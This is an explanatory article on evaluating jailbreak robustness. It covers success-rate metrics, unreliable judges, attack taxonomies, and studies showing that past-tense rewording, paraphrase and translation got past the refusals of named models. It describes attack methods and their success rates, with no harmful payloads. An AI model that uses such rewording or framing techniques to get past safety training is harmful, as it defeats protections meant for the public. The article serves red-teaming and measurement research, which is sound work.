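# How Well Safety Training Resists New Kinds of Jailbreak, Compared with New Wordings of Old Ones

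## What are safety training and jailbreaks?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece from the text so far. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build chat assistants on these models. To keep the assistants from helping with crime or violence, the companies add safety training, which is fine-tuning (further training) that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests or handle them safely. A jailbreak is an input changed so that a safety-trained model answers a request it would normally refuse.

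Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT came out, and developers have since trained their models against the known ones. But developers can only train on attacks that somebody has already found. Some future attacks will be reworded versions of old ones, while others will work in ways unlike anything in the training. A model might resist the reworded attacks and still fail against the new kinds. Finding out whether it does requires knowing roughly what safety training involves and exactly what a jailbreak test counts.

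### How a model comes to refuse

The developer first pretrains the model by running it over an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and adjusting its weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until its predictions improve. The model picks up facts, languages, file formats and codes, including many that nobody set out to teach it, but it does not learn to refuse reliably. According to *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a model without safety alignment would answer a malicious question completely and directly, just as it answers a benign one.

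*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) illustrates its work on early chat models with the mild example of a user asking which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign. Cutting one down is vandalism and could cause a crash, but the answer is widely known.

Developers train models to refuse in several ways. In supervised fine-tuning, they show the model harmful requests paired with good replies and train it to imitate the replies. For the stop sign, the reply might decline and suggest calling the road authority if the sign is in the wrong place. In reinforcement learning from feedback, the model produces several answers of its own, a person or another model chooses among them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make answers like the preferred one more likely. Developers also use testers known as red teams, who try to break the model, and then train it on the attacks that worked,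 paired with safe replies. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, outlines a similar process, in which fine-tuning follows pretraining and paid crowd workers help by choosing between answers and attacking the model.

Safety training can't cover every way of asking. If the stop sign question has ten places where any of four words or phrases would do, it has 4¹⁰ wordings, slightly more than a million, even before anyone translates it, spreads it over several messages or sets it inside a story. So developers train on a sample and rely on generalisation, meaning that the model has to extend its refusals to inputs it never saw in training. How far they extend is hard to predict from the training data. Wei and colleagues pointed out that pretraining uses more data, and more varied data, than safety training, which leaves room for inputs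 that a model can understand but has never learned to refuse.

### The request and the attack

The harmful request is the question about the stop sign, and the attack is whatever the person does to that question before sending it, such as translating it or presenting it as fiction. Wei and colleagues call the original prompt P and the altered one P′. They count a jailbreak as successful when the model receives P′ and gives an on-topic response to P. They use a third label, "unclear", for replies that neither refuse nor address the request.

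*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of jailbreak attacks and defences, describes an attack as a transformation T that turns a request P into a new prompt, P′ = T(P). A tester can apply one T to hundreds of requests, or hundreds of different Ts to a single request, such as the stop sign question. A test that applies one attack to 500 harmful requests therefore covers many harms but only one way of asking, and it provides almost no information about how the model would respond to a different attack.

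The split also determines what to show the judge, which is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Xu and colleagues give the judge the original request and the model's answer, but not the disguised version of the request, because the transformation may have changed the text so much that its intent is no longer obvious. If somebody translates the stop sign question and the model replies with a note on the grammar, the attack has failed, even if the note is helpful.

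The definition in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) includes a transformation that leaves the request unchanged. This provides the baseline for all the others, which is how often the model answers the request with no attack.

### Counting successes

Researchers usually summarise a test with the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer within a stated number of attempts. In a form equivalent to the one that Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give:

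ASR(J, K) = (S₁ + S₂ + … + Sₙ) / n

Here n is the number of harmful requests in the test and K is the number of attempts allowed for each. Sᵢ equals 1 if judge J counts at least one of the answers to request i as harmful, and 0 otherwise. The name is slightly misleading, as Chouldechova and colleagues note, because the rate is a share of goals met and doesn't directly measure the share of individual attacks that work. The widely used benchmark *HarmBench* (2024) instead defines the rate as a share of test cases, with one deterministic answer to each.

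The J and the K matter a great deal. Take an invented test with ten harmful requests, one of them about the stop sign, and one attack. A lenient judge counts any reply that does not refuse. A strict judge counts only replies that give the information the request asked for. On the stop sign question the model refuses twice, then produces a rambling tale about a road crew with no tools in it, refuses again, and on the fifth attempt lists the tools. The lenient judge records a success from the third attempt, and the strict judge only at the fifth. Over all ten requests the results might come out like this:

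| Attempts per request | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| 3 | 5 of 10 (50%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| 5 | 7 of 10 (70%) | 4 of 10 (40%) |

The model and the attack are the same in every cell, yet somebody could report 10% or 70%.

Repeating a harmful request can be enough to get a harmful answer, even without a jailbreak. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that with p at 1%, 90 tries bring the chance to about 60%. Real attempts are not always independent and requests differ in difficulty, so this is more an illustration than a forecast. They also tested repeated attempts on Llama 2, a small open-weight model from 2023 (one whose weights anybody can download), using 50 harmful requests with no attack. With one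 answer per request, the success rate was 0% by all three of their measures. With 100 answers per request, it was 100% by a check for refusal phrases, 80% by a trained classifier, and 50% by a language model following a written rubric. An informal reading by hand gave about 42%. The exact figures should not be carried over to current systems, because they come from one old model and a small set of requests, but a single refusal still seems too little evidence to call a model safe against a request.

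Some published comparisons of jailbreaks are misleading because they gave one attack more tries than another. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their own method, which varies the settings a model uses to generate text, against 31% for an established attack. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the 89% came from the best of 392 answers per request and the 31% from a single answer. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance of success per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success. The gap may partly reflect a better method, but we can't tell from those two numbers.

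An attack's measured success rate also depends on the judge used to score the responses. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming and found that 23 gave no definition of harm and only five developed their own. They then ran eight judges from that literature on the same 1,040 responses from two older open-weight models under one attack. The measured success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%, while a human annotator found 4.2% for one model and 5.0% for the other. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses, nearly all of them failed attacks. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 successes the annotator had found.

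Two of the judges even disagreed about which model was weaker, though only one of the two gaps held up statistically. That one came from OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 34 responses from Llama 3 that the annotator did not count. A check for refusal phrases identified 32 of those as refusals, mostly to requests about bombs or other weapons; the tool scores the response alone and reacts to the topic. (There was a single annotator, the first author, so the human labels are themselves one reading among several.)

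Huang and colleagues tested eight existing judging methods on a harder set of 330 responses, from which they had removed the explicit refusals. The methods agreed with the human labels between 29% and 81% of the time. Part of the disagreement arose because the labels required a complete, on-topic answer, while some of the methods had been built to look for something else. Accuracy is also not a very helpful measure here, because fewer than a quarter of the responses were successful jailbreaks, and one method reached 78% without detecting any of them.

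Would it be enough for everyone to use the same judge? Unfortunately not, if the judge makes different mistakes on different material. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected measured rate as

measured rate = (hit rate × true rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − true rate))

where the hit rate is the share of real successes that the judge catches and the false alarm rate is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. Yet one system measures 46% and the other 60%. Those figures follow if the judge has a hit rate of 76% and a false alarm rate of 16% on the first system, against 90% and 30% on the second.

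The same arithmetic applies when researchers compare two attacks on one model, including a reworded attack and a new kind. An unusual form of input can confuse a model, and a confused reply often contains no refusal. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages that are rare in training data and tried them on three small models. The refusal-phrase check counted 144 of 150 cases as successes, while the language model with the rubric counted 4. When they read 50 of one model's replies, they found that 31 only translated the request back into English. A test with the wrong judge can therefore make an unfamiliar attack look highly effective when the model has only misunderstood it.

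### Refusing too much

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests, such as questions about how road crews replace a damaged stop sign or what the fine is for stealing one. Training that teaches a model to refuse anything near a harmful topic can lower the attack success rate while raising over-refusal. In the extreme case, a model that refuses every input has an attack success rate of zero but is useless. An attack success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests.

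Some developers report both measures. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, released in July, reports that the model kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while its over-refusal rate was among the lowest of recent models. Anthropic's September results for Mythos 5.1 were more mixed. The model rarely over-refused, but it gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. These results come from Anthropic's own tests, and neither isolates safety training as the cause.

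A jailbreak can also have a low success rate because the model is not capable enough to follow it. When Huang and colleagues re-tested 11 attacks on 12 models, some smaller models had lower rates than larger ones because they could not follow the more complicated attack instructions and went off topic. A model that is safe from a disguised request only because it cannot read it would lose that protection once it became capable enough to do so. To distinguish inability from resistance, a tester can put a harmless question in the same disguise and see whether the model answers it.

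### A model and the system around it

Most people use a model through a product in which the developer has added other defences. Xu and colleagues sort defences into five types by where they act: filters on the input, safety instructions in the system prompt (standing text that the operator places before the conversation), fine-tuning of the model itself, controls on how the model generates text, and filters on the output. Safety training is a type of fine-tuning. The filters are often guard models, which are separate classifiers that screen the main model's input or output.

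Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 illustrate the distinction between safety training and added safeguards because they have identical weights. Fable 5.1 is the version for general use, with extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic relaxes some of those safeguards for the vetted users of Mythos 5.1, and it notes which version it tested in each evaluation. The company reports that it found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1 with its classifiers running. The same document reports somewhat weaker results for Mythos 5.1 on single harmful requests, but the two findings do not conflict because they concern different kinds of request. The Fable 5.1 result does not prove that the safety training is good, since the classifiers may be responsible for it. The classifiers also over-refuse, and Anthropic expects them to keep blocking some benign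 uses while it works on their accuracy.

A model's standing instructions, called the system prompt, also affect how it handles harmful requests. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 5 handled these requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt contains safety instructions, than through the API with no system prompt.

In some products, the reply may come from a model other than the one under test. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes how certain requests to Claude Fable 5, the predecessor of Fable 5.1, about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry go to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A harmless reply to a disguised request in one of those areas might therefore reflect the routing or the safety training of Opus 4.8, rather than how Fable 5 would have answered.

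## When is an attack new, and when is it an old one reworded?

A jailbreak is new only if it uses a new method of attack, however unusual the request. Suppose someone disguises a question about which tools cut down a stop sign by putting it in a story about a road crew. Someone who uses the same story to ask about stealing the sign is reusing an old attack. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026), a test published by an industry consortium, classifies the type of harm, or "hazard", separately from the attack.

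Attacks change by degrees, though, and it helps to separate five levels.

| Level | What changes | The stop sign question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Request reworded | The words of the request, with no other disguise | "Equipment" replaces "tools" |
| 2. Known attack reworded | The text around the request | The road crew story, retold with other names |
| 3. Modified variant of a known attack | A setting or a part of the attack | A film script takes the place of the story |
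| 4. New combination of known attacks | Which attacks appear together | The story, translated into Welsh |
| 5. New way of working | The means by which the attack gets an answer | No existing attack to point to |

The first two levels are surface variation, where the wording changes but the attack works the same way. The fifth is structural novelty, where the attack works in a way that the model's safety training did not cover. Attacks that work the same way form an attack family. A change at the third level normally stays within one family, but people disagree about the fourth.

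Current examples of the fifth level are hard to give, because any attack that can be named is already known to somebody. But for a model whose safety training contained only typed text, a photograph of the stop sign question written by hand would be at the fifth level, at least until the developer trained a successor on such photographs.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a test of commercial models by the research organisation FAR.AI, uses terms that fit this scale fairly well. The researchers call a single technique a primitive and an arrangement of two or more a composite. A variant has every detail fixed, such as the file format in which the request appears. In these terms, levels 2 and 3 produce new variants, level 4 a new composite and level 5 a new primitive. The researchers usually rewrote techniques they took from public sources, because they expected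 developers to have patched the exact versions that had circulated widely. They evidently thought that even a level 2 change could matter.

Variants of one attack may also succeed on different requests. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes two measures of this:

variant sensitivity = (best success rate − mean success rate) / best success rate

union coverage = requests on which at least one variant succeeds / all requests tested

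If three versions of the road crew story succeed on four, three and two of the same ten requests, the best rate is 40% and the mean is 30%, so the variant sensitivity is 0.25. Union coverage could range from 40%, if the weaker versions succeed only where the best one does, to 90%, if no two versions succeed on the same request. A model can therefore refuse one version of an attack and answer a similar version that nobody would call new.

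### Sorting attacks by how they work

Usually people decide whether an attack is new by sorting the known ones according to how they work and checking whether the latest one fits. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, built a tree for attacks that consist of a single message. It has four families at the top:

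- Perturbation changes the surface of a request and keeps its meaning.
- Encoding abuse puts the request into a code or an unusual format.
- Overt carriers openly tell the model to set its rules aside or to play a character who has none.
- Composition and ordering depends on how the parts of the message fit together.

Below these are eight categories and seventeen specific mechanisms. Each attack goes under only its dominant mechanism. Ordinary rewording is included as a type of perturbation, so a change at the first level of the scale can itself be an attack.

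The same paper gives a procedure for attacks that don't fit any existing branch of its tree. People first write down what is different about the attack and propose a new branch. They then look for other attacks that use the same trick, add the branch temporarily, and sort the whole collection again. The branch stays only if the new tree explains more than the old one did. This is a sensible way to keep a benchmark stable. But because the search is meant to check that the mechanism recurs, the first attack of its kind could end up in an old branch, even though it is the one that someone worried about unforeseen attacks would most want to count.

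Research groups also draw different trees. *Guarding the Guardrails* has seven families: impersonation, persuasion, privilege escalation, cognitive overload, obfuscation, goal conflict and data poisoning. Xu and colleagues also have seven types, but they define some of them by how the attacker finds the prompt. One type covers attacks written by another language model, and another covers attacks found using the target's internal signals, such as the probabilities it gives to words. If a person and a language model independently reword the stop sign question into the same sentence, the target receives identical text, but only the model's version belongs to the type for attacks written by a model. The MLCommons tree partly shares this problem. Its branches are meant to depend only on what a reader can observe in the prompt, but within perturbation it separates edits made by hand from those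 found by automated search.

*Beyond Surface-Level Detection* (2025) includes instructions for having a language model do the sorting instead of a committee. The model receives a candidate manipulation and a list of known ones, and it labels the candidate novel only if it cannot reasonably match it to anything on the list. This is faster and probably more consistent, but the label depends on the list, so an old attack can be labeled novel if its entry is missing.

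### Measuring the difference

A number would be more convenient than these judgements, and one candidate is the distance between text embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes from a text, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An attack would count as new if its embedding were far from those of all known attacks.

There is a little evidence that jailbreaks are harder to detect when they differ more in meaning from known ones. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) reports tests of a small classifier trained to detect jailbreaks, with every example of one type held out of training each time. Detection fell furthest for appeals to ethics, which the researchers considered the most distinct in meaning. The classifier missed 8% of those attempts, although it was still very good at ranking jailbreaks above harmless prompts.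 This pattern rests on one type, and the amount of training data varied from test to test. Three of the other types belonged to a single group, so when one was held out, the classifier could presumably still learn from the other two. The tests also used a detector rather than a chat model with safety training.

The larger problem is that embeddings reflect everything a text is about. If the same story is used to ask about the stop sign and about forging a bus pass, the two prompts can have distant embeddings although the attack is identical. The reverse happens with translation. A good multilingual embedding places the Welsh version of a question close to the English one, but the model's safety training may have contained no Welsh. *The Structural Safety Generalization Problem* (Broomfield, Gibbs and colleagues, 2025) suggests using embeddings for the opposite purpose, as evidence that two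 inputs mean the same thing. An attack can therefore work in a new way even when its embedding is close to that of an old one.

A second candidate is the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. These are closer to what matters because they depend on the model as well as the text. They also vary with topic and language, so a raw difference shows very little. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026) addresses this by building each prompt from a goal and a framing, then varying one while keeping the other fixed. One harmless goal, advice on protecting one's own work from piracy, appears both as a film script and as a documentary drama. A tester could likewise keep the road crew story fixed and change the goal from cutting down a stop sign to lawfully replacing a damaged one. Whatever the activations had in common would then more plausibly come from the story.

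This measure requires access to a model's activations, which outsiders usually don't have for commercial models. A worse problem is that some attacks may work because the model processes them much as it does ordinary harmless requests. Their activations would then look ordinary, so the measure would rate them as familiar even if safety training had missed them completely.

The last candidate criterion is performance, by which an attack is new if it defeats a model that resists all the known attacks. This makes the main question of jailbreak testing, whether safety training resists new attacks, unanswerable, because new attacks would defeat the model by definition, whatever its safety training. If a model resisted a really unfamiliar attack, the attack would count as old and the model would get no credit for resisting something new.

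Judging whether an attack is new by how often it succeeds also causes errors in both directions. A new attack can look old because it fails on a model too weak to follow it, a problem that Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026) also met when they tested 20 attacks on 11 models in *SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*. If an old attack is reworded and tried enough times, it can succeed by luck and be mistaken for a new one. Xu and colleagues point out that two attacks with equal success rates may exploit different weaknesses. The tester therefore has to decide which attacks are new before looking at the results, which can then show whether the distinction matters.

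### The same meaning in another form

Broomfield and colleagues avoid the word "new" and ask whether a model treats two versions of the same request alike. Their definition starts with two sets of inputs and a one-to-one link M between them. One set might hold harmful questions in English and the other the same questions in Welsh, so that M pairs the stop sign question with its translation. The link is structural if the two inputs in every pair are semantically equivalent, which takes two conditions:

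1. The inputs convey the same core meaning, either because their embeddings are similar enough or because a clearly specified and reasonable transformation, such as translation, turns one into the other.
2. The inputs are equally harmful. If I(x) is 1 for a harmful input and 0 for a harmless one, then I(x) = I(y).

A system is M-link safe if a safe response to any input in one set guarantees a safe response to the linked input in the other. Write s(x) = 1 when the response to x is safe. For every linked pair x and y, the requirement is

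if s(x) = 1, then s(y) = 1

and the same with x and y exchanged, if the guarantee is to run both ways. A model that refuses the stop sign question in English and answers it in Welsh fails the test. The definition then extends from single links to classes of them, such as all translations or all ways of dividing a request among messages. Broomfield and colleagues would consider the problem solved when a system could be made safe on every reasonable class.

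This definition has a clear advantage over the measures above. The tester states the change in advance and keeps the meaning the same, so a difference in safety must come from the form of the request or from randomness in the answers, which repeated attempts can help rule out. The tester also doesn't need a catalogue of known attacks.

The M-link safety guarantee applies only where one of the two responses is safe, so a model that answers both versions of every harmful question is perfectly M-link safe. A model that refuses everything also passes, so M-link safety means little without the rates of harmful answers and over-refusal.

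"Structure" in this definition means the form in which a meaning reaches the model. Translation changes structure, and the paper's examples of such vulnerabilities even include a change of tense, which most people would call rewording. Structural novelty is narrower than this definition in one respect, because translating a request into Welsh changes its structure for every model but is novel only for a model whose safety training did not cover translated requests. It is also wider, because it can include attacks that change the meaning of the input. For example, adding a demand that conflicts with the model's rules changes what the request means, so the attack falls outside the definition, but the demand could still work in a way the safety training did not cover.

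Even within equal meaning, the authors narrow the problem further. They prefer to study attacks that people can explain, and that carry over between models and between harmful goals. This makes experiments more manageable, but a model could pass all of them and remain vulnerable to an attack that nobody can explain. (Their own experiments found that safety often did not carry over from one form to another.)

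### Is a new combination a new attack?

If every combination of existing techniques counts as a new attack, there will be too many new attacks, none of which requires a new idea. Timm and colleagues collected 67 techniques, mostly from public sources. These can be combined into more than 10⁸ distinct variants, even with a limit of one encoding, translation or similar transformation per attack.

Some evidence also suggests that expert-chosen combinations exploit the same weaknesses as random ones. In June and July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 variants assembled at random and 500 chosen by an experienced attacker. They counted universal jailbreaks, meaning single attacks that succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of harm.

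| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert variants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46.2%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The expert succeeded far more often, but mostly with the same combinations of model and area of harm. Across the ten pairings of the two weaker models with the five areas of harm, the rank correlation between random and expert success rates was 0.93. The report concludes that expertise makes attacks on existing weak points more effective but doesn't uncover different ones.

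That conclusion seems stronger than the evidence. The ten pairings differ by model and by type of harm, so the correlation shows that random and expert attacks succeed on the same topics, but they could do so by different means. More importantly, Timm and colleagues built both pools by combining techniques. Comparing good combinations with arbitrary ones can't show whether a combination does something its parts would not do alone. The two zeros also don't show that safety training covers combinations, since the companies may have other safeguards around those models.

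A combination of old attacks arguably counts as new, because a model that has learned to refuse each one may still answer when they are combined. Its safety training may, for example, have included stories in English and plain questions in Welsh, but no stories in Welsh. Timm and colleagues advise developers to extend their defences to combinations of common attacks, which suggests that protection against the parts is not enough. Combining attacks can also weaken them. Timm and colleagues allowed only one transformation at a time because chaining several tended to produce prompts the models could not parse.

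Taxonomies can hide the fact that an attack combines techniques. Under the MLCommons rules, the translated story goes under stories or translations, depending on which dominates, and never under both. If neither clearly dominates, the current tree leaves it out. Hong, Wu and colleagues, who reviewed 272 studies, give each attack every label that applies, because a single dominant label would conceal such mixtures. This preserves more information but makes it harder to tell which mechanism made an attack succeed.

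A tester can check whether results for the parts of a combination predict the result for the whole. Suppose the story alone succeeds on two of ten requests, the translation alone on one, and the translated story on seven, with as many total attempts for the combination as for both parts together. At least four of those seven are requests on which neither part worked alone. The combination still uses only known techniques, so this wouldn't put it at the fifth level. But it would show that results for the parts poorly predict the result for the whole, so the combination itself has to be tested. That is a good reason to give combinations their own level and report them separately, whichever label people prefer.

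### New to people or new to the model?

The second dispute is about who or what an attack has to be new to. A taxonomy records the attacks researchers know about, but a model's safety training depends on what its developer put into it. If a company's testers found an attack last year and the company trained against it without publicizing it, the attack is new to the public but already covered in the model's training. An obscure code from an old puzzle book might be publicly known but missing from that training.

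The strongest reason to judge novelty by the training data is that generalisation only makes sense relative to that data. An attack can be out-of-distribution for one model's safety training (unlike the examples in it) but similar to examples in the safety training of that model's successor, so a test result has no clear meaning unless we know which is the case. If a model refuses the stop sign question in Welsh, it may have extended its refusals from English, or it may have been trained on thousands of Welsh examples. Only the first explanation would be a reason to expect it to handle another unfamiliar form of attack.

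Outsiders rarely see the data models are trained on. Maple, Yucel and colleagues observe that the more of a benchmark's prompts and methods are public, the harder it is to show that the tested models weren't trained on them. They therefore keep their attacks secret. All of these attacks come from known classes, however, so secrecy protects the exact prompts more than the ideas behind them.

Researchers who can't see the training data tend to infer its contents from the model's behavior. Broomfield and colleagues noticed that one model refused many harmless inputs in unusual forms, and suggested that codes probably appear more often in safety training than in pretraining. They may well be right. But if a refusal counts as evidence that training covered a form, and an answer as evidence that it did not, then new attacks are again being defined by the model's performance, which is circular.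 No result could then show that a model had resisted something it was never trained on.

People can judge whether an attack is new without private data. Anyone can apply a published taxonomy, and an attack keeps its label from one model to the next, so models can be compared. But the label may have nothing to do with what a given model has learned.

Even if a developer published all its training data, someone would still have to judge which attacks are new. If the data included the road crew story but no film scripts, they would have to decide whether the story covers the script. Searching for exact copies would be too strict, because almost any rewording would count as new, and embedding distance has the faults already described. The judgement depends on whether the two attacks work in the same way, which is the question a taxonomy is meant to answer.

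Telling whether an attack is new therefore requires both people to define the families and a training record to show which of them the model was trained on. A developer, or a researcher who trains a model for the purpose, can meet both requirements by removing a whole family from the training data and then testing the model on it. An outsider testing a commercial model has weaker evidence, such as the date an attack became public. If the model was released before that date and has not changed since, its developer did not train it on the published version, though the company's own testers may have found something similar.

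## Does safety training hold when a request is reworded?

In 2024, rewording a harmful request often got past safety training, even though a model trained to refuse a request should need to generalise only a little to refuse it in other words. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) found that leading models of the time refused harmful requests in the present tense but answered many of them in the past tense. For example, instead of asking which tools cut down a stop sign, a user would ask which tools people had used to cut one down.

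### The past-tense study

Andriushchenko and Flammarion took 100 harmful requests, covering ten areas of harm, from the public benchmark JailbreakBench. A language model rewrote each request in the past tense 20 times, and the attack succeeded on a request if at least one of the 20 answers was judged harmful. GPT-4 was the main judge. They instructed a second judge, Llama 3 70B, to count an answer only if it contained specific harmful details.

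| Model | Direct request (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (GPT-4 judge) | Past tense (Llama 3 judge) | Future tense (GPT-4 judge) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 0% | 27% | 9% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 25% | 5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 74% | 47% | 25% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 74% | 51% | 59% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 6% | 82% | 41% | 39% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1% | 83% | 66% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 65% | 61% |
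| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 56% | 94% |

The Llama 3 judge gave lower success rates throughout, but the rise is still large, since its rates for direct requests were 1% for GPT-4o and 0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Llama 3 8B had the lowest rates and was the only model run with a system prompt written to strengthen refusals.

The future tense worked less well than the past tense on every model, and hardly at all on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both are changes at the first level of the scale, where only the words of the request differ, but a tester who had tried only the future tense would have badly underestimated how well the past tense works. On most models, nearly all requests about hacking and fraud succeeded. Fewer succeeded for harassment, disinformation and sexual content, perhaps because those requests contain words that mark them as harmful in any tense.

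R2D2 is a research model whose developers trained it against one automated attack, which searches for a string of characters to add to a request. That training evidently didn't protect it from a change of tense. But 23% of direct requests already worked on R2D2, so the 98% success rate after the change of tense is weak evidence about this kind of training in general.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion compared the past tense with the same automated attack on two OpenAI models, using strings that had worked against Vicuna, an older open-weight model. By the Llama 3 judge, the strings and the past tense each succeeded on 47% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, the strings succeeded on 1% and the past tense on 65%. The researchers concluded that developers can patch known attacks while their newer models remain vulnerable to new ones. This is plausible, though the strings may also have failed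 because nobody had tuned them to GPT-4o.

OpenAI's first reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, did not do much better. Rewording requests in the past tense succeeded 84% of the time on o1-mini and 78% on o1-preview. However, many of the answers were vaguer, and the success rate was only 50% for each model when Llama 3 was the judge.

All of these models are now old, so their exact rates are a poor guide to current models. But the experiment still shows how much a model's refusals can depend on a detail that no human reader would think important.

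### What twenty attempts measure

The direct requests seem to have had one try each, while the past-tense versions had 20, so part of the rise could come from repeated attempts. Most of it doesn't, because a single past-tense attempt on GPT-4o succeeded for 57% of requests. That is the fairer figure to compare with the 1% for direct requests.

If every request had the same independent 57% chance of success per attempt, the success rate after 20 attempts would be practically 100% (1 − 0.43²⁰). The measured rate was 88%, and all 20 attempts failed on 12 of the 100 requests, so some requests must be far harder than others. For example, if 88 requests had a 65% chance of success per attempt and the other 12 had none, the first attempt would succeed on about 57 requests, and 20 attempts would succeed on 88. The real chances surely vary more than this, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion did find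 that success rates often began to level off after about ten attempts, as they would if the remaining requests were mostly hard ones.

This also means nobody can calculate a 20-attempt rate from a single-attempt rate without knowing how difficulty varies. The formula gives only an upper limit, because uneven difficulty always lowers the result.

More attempts also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers, with independent errors, it would record at least one success for about a third of requests after 20 tries each, even if the attack never worked.

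Even with far more attempts, results vary between prompts. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes an attack that sends many slightly altered copies of a prompt to mid-sized open-weight models. Around 10,000 tries were enough for most prompts, but some would have needed more. The success rate did not follow a fixed power law, the simple curve that earlier work suggested, so extrapolating from a few hundred tries is risky.

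### Repairing one gap

A developer can close the past-tense gap by training the model to refuse past-tense requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of their 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. They added varying numbers of ordinary conversations so that the model would not learn to refuse everything. They measured over-refusal with 100 harmless requests on similar topics.

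| Share of refusals in the fine-tuning data | Past-tense success (GPT-4 judge) | Over-refusal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No fine-tuning | 74% | 3% |
| 2% | 24% | 6% |
| 5% | 0% | 22% |
| 10% | 2% | 32% |
| 30% | 0% | 61% |

With 5% refusals in the mix, the attack stopped working, but the model refused more than a fifth of the harmless requests. (The 2% in the next row is a single request out of 50.) The mildest mix looks better, since it cut the attack's success by two thirds and added only three percentage points of over-refusal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion thought more data would improve the trade-off further, which seems reasonable given that they used a few hundred examples and one fixed refusal sentence.

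The 50 test requests were new to the model, but it had already trained on past-tense wording. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to refuse past-tense requests beyond those it trained on, but not that it became any better at handling rewordings outside its training. A simple check would have been to test the repaired model on the future tense, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion report no such result.

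### Plain paraphrases

Tests of other rewordings can help show whether the past tense is typical or an unusually bad case. In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) used the same benchmark of 100 requests and produced about 1,000 new versions of each. One set consisted of plain paraphrases. Each question in the other set included details from a possible answer, as in asking whether a certain saw could cut through a steel signpost. The language model that wrote the questions was not told to get around a refusal.

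GPT-4o refused all of the original questions. But for 67% of them, it gave a harmful answer to at least one paraphrase, and for 89%, it did so for at least one answer-guided question. Repetition alone doesn't explain these results, because GPT-4o answered only 3% of the questions when Addepalli and colleagues asked each one 100 times in its original wording, at a setting that allows some randomness.

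These are alarming numbers until one remembers that each request had 1,000 chances. The requirement of a single success hides how rare the successes were:

| Successes required per 1,000 versions (GPT-4o) | Paraphrases | Answer-guided questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At least 1 | 67% | 89% |
| At least 10 | 38% | 68% |
| At least 100 | 6% | 8% |

On average, only 22 of the 1,000 paraphrases (about 2%) worked. Six of the 100 requests accounted for more than a quarter of the successes, and a third of the requests had none.

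The 2% for an ordinary paraphrase is well below the 57% for one past-tense attempt on GPT-4o. By the formula above, 20 paraphrases chosen at random would succeed on at most about 37% of requests, compared with 88% for 20 past-tense versions. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different judges and randomness settings, and perhaps different versions of GPT-4o, but those differences probably don't explain such a wide gap. The gap suggests that "rewording" covers at least two things. A paraphrase asks for the same information in the same way, whereas a question about what people did in the past resembles the history questions that models answer all the time.

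The older models in the study showed a different pattern. Mistral 7B answered 35% of the original questions and, on average, 35.7% of the paraphrases, but only 9.5% of the answer-guided questions. Addepalli and colleagues suspect that the newer models had seen the benchmark's questions in training and the older ones had not. If so, GPT-4o's perfect record on the originals partly reflects familiarity with them, and the paraphrases measure what it had learned more accurately.

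### Have these gaps closed?

The gaps now look small on most large commercial models when a request is reworded once in an ordinary way. They remain when the style changes, where results vary greatly between companies, and when people can try many wordings.

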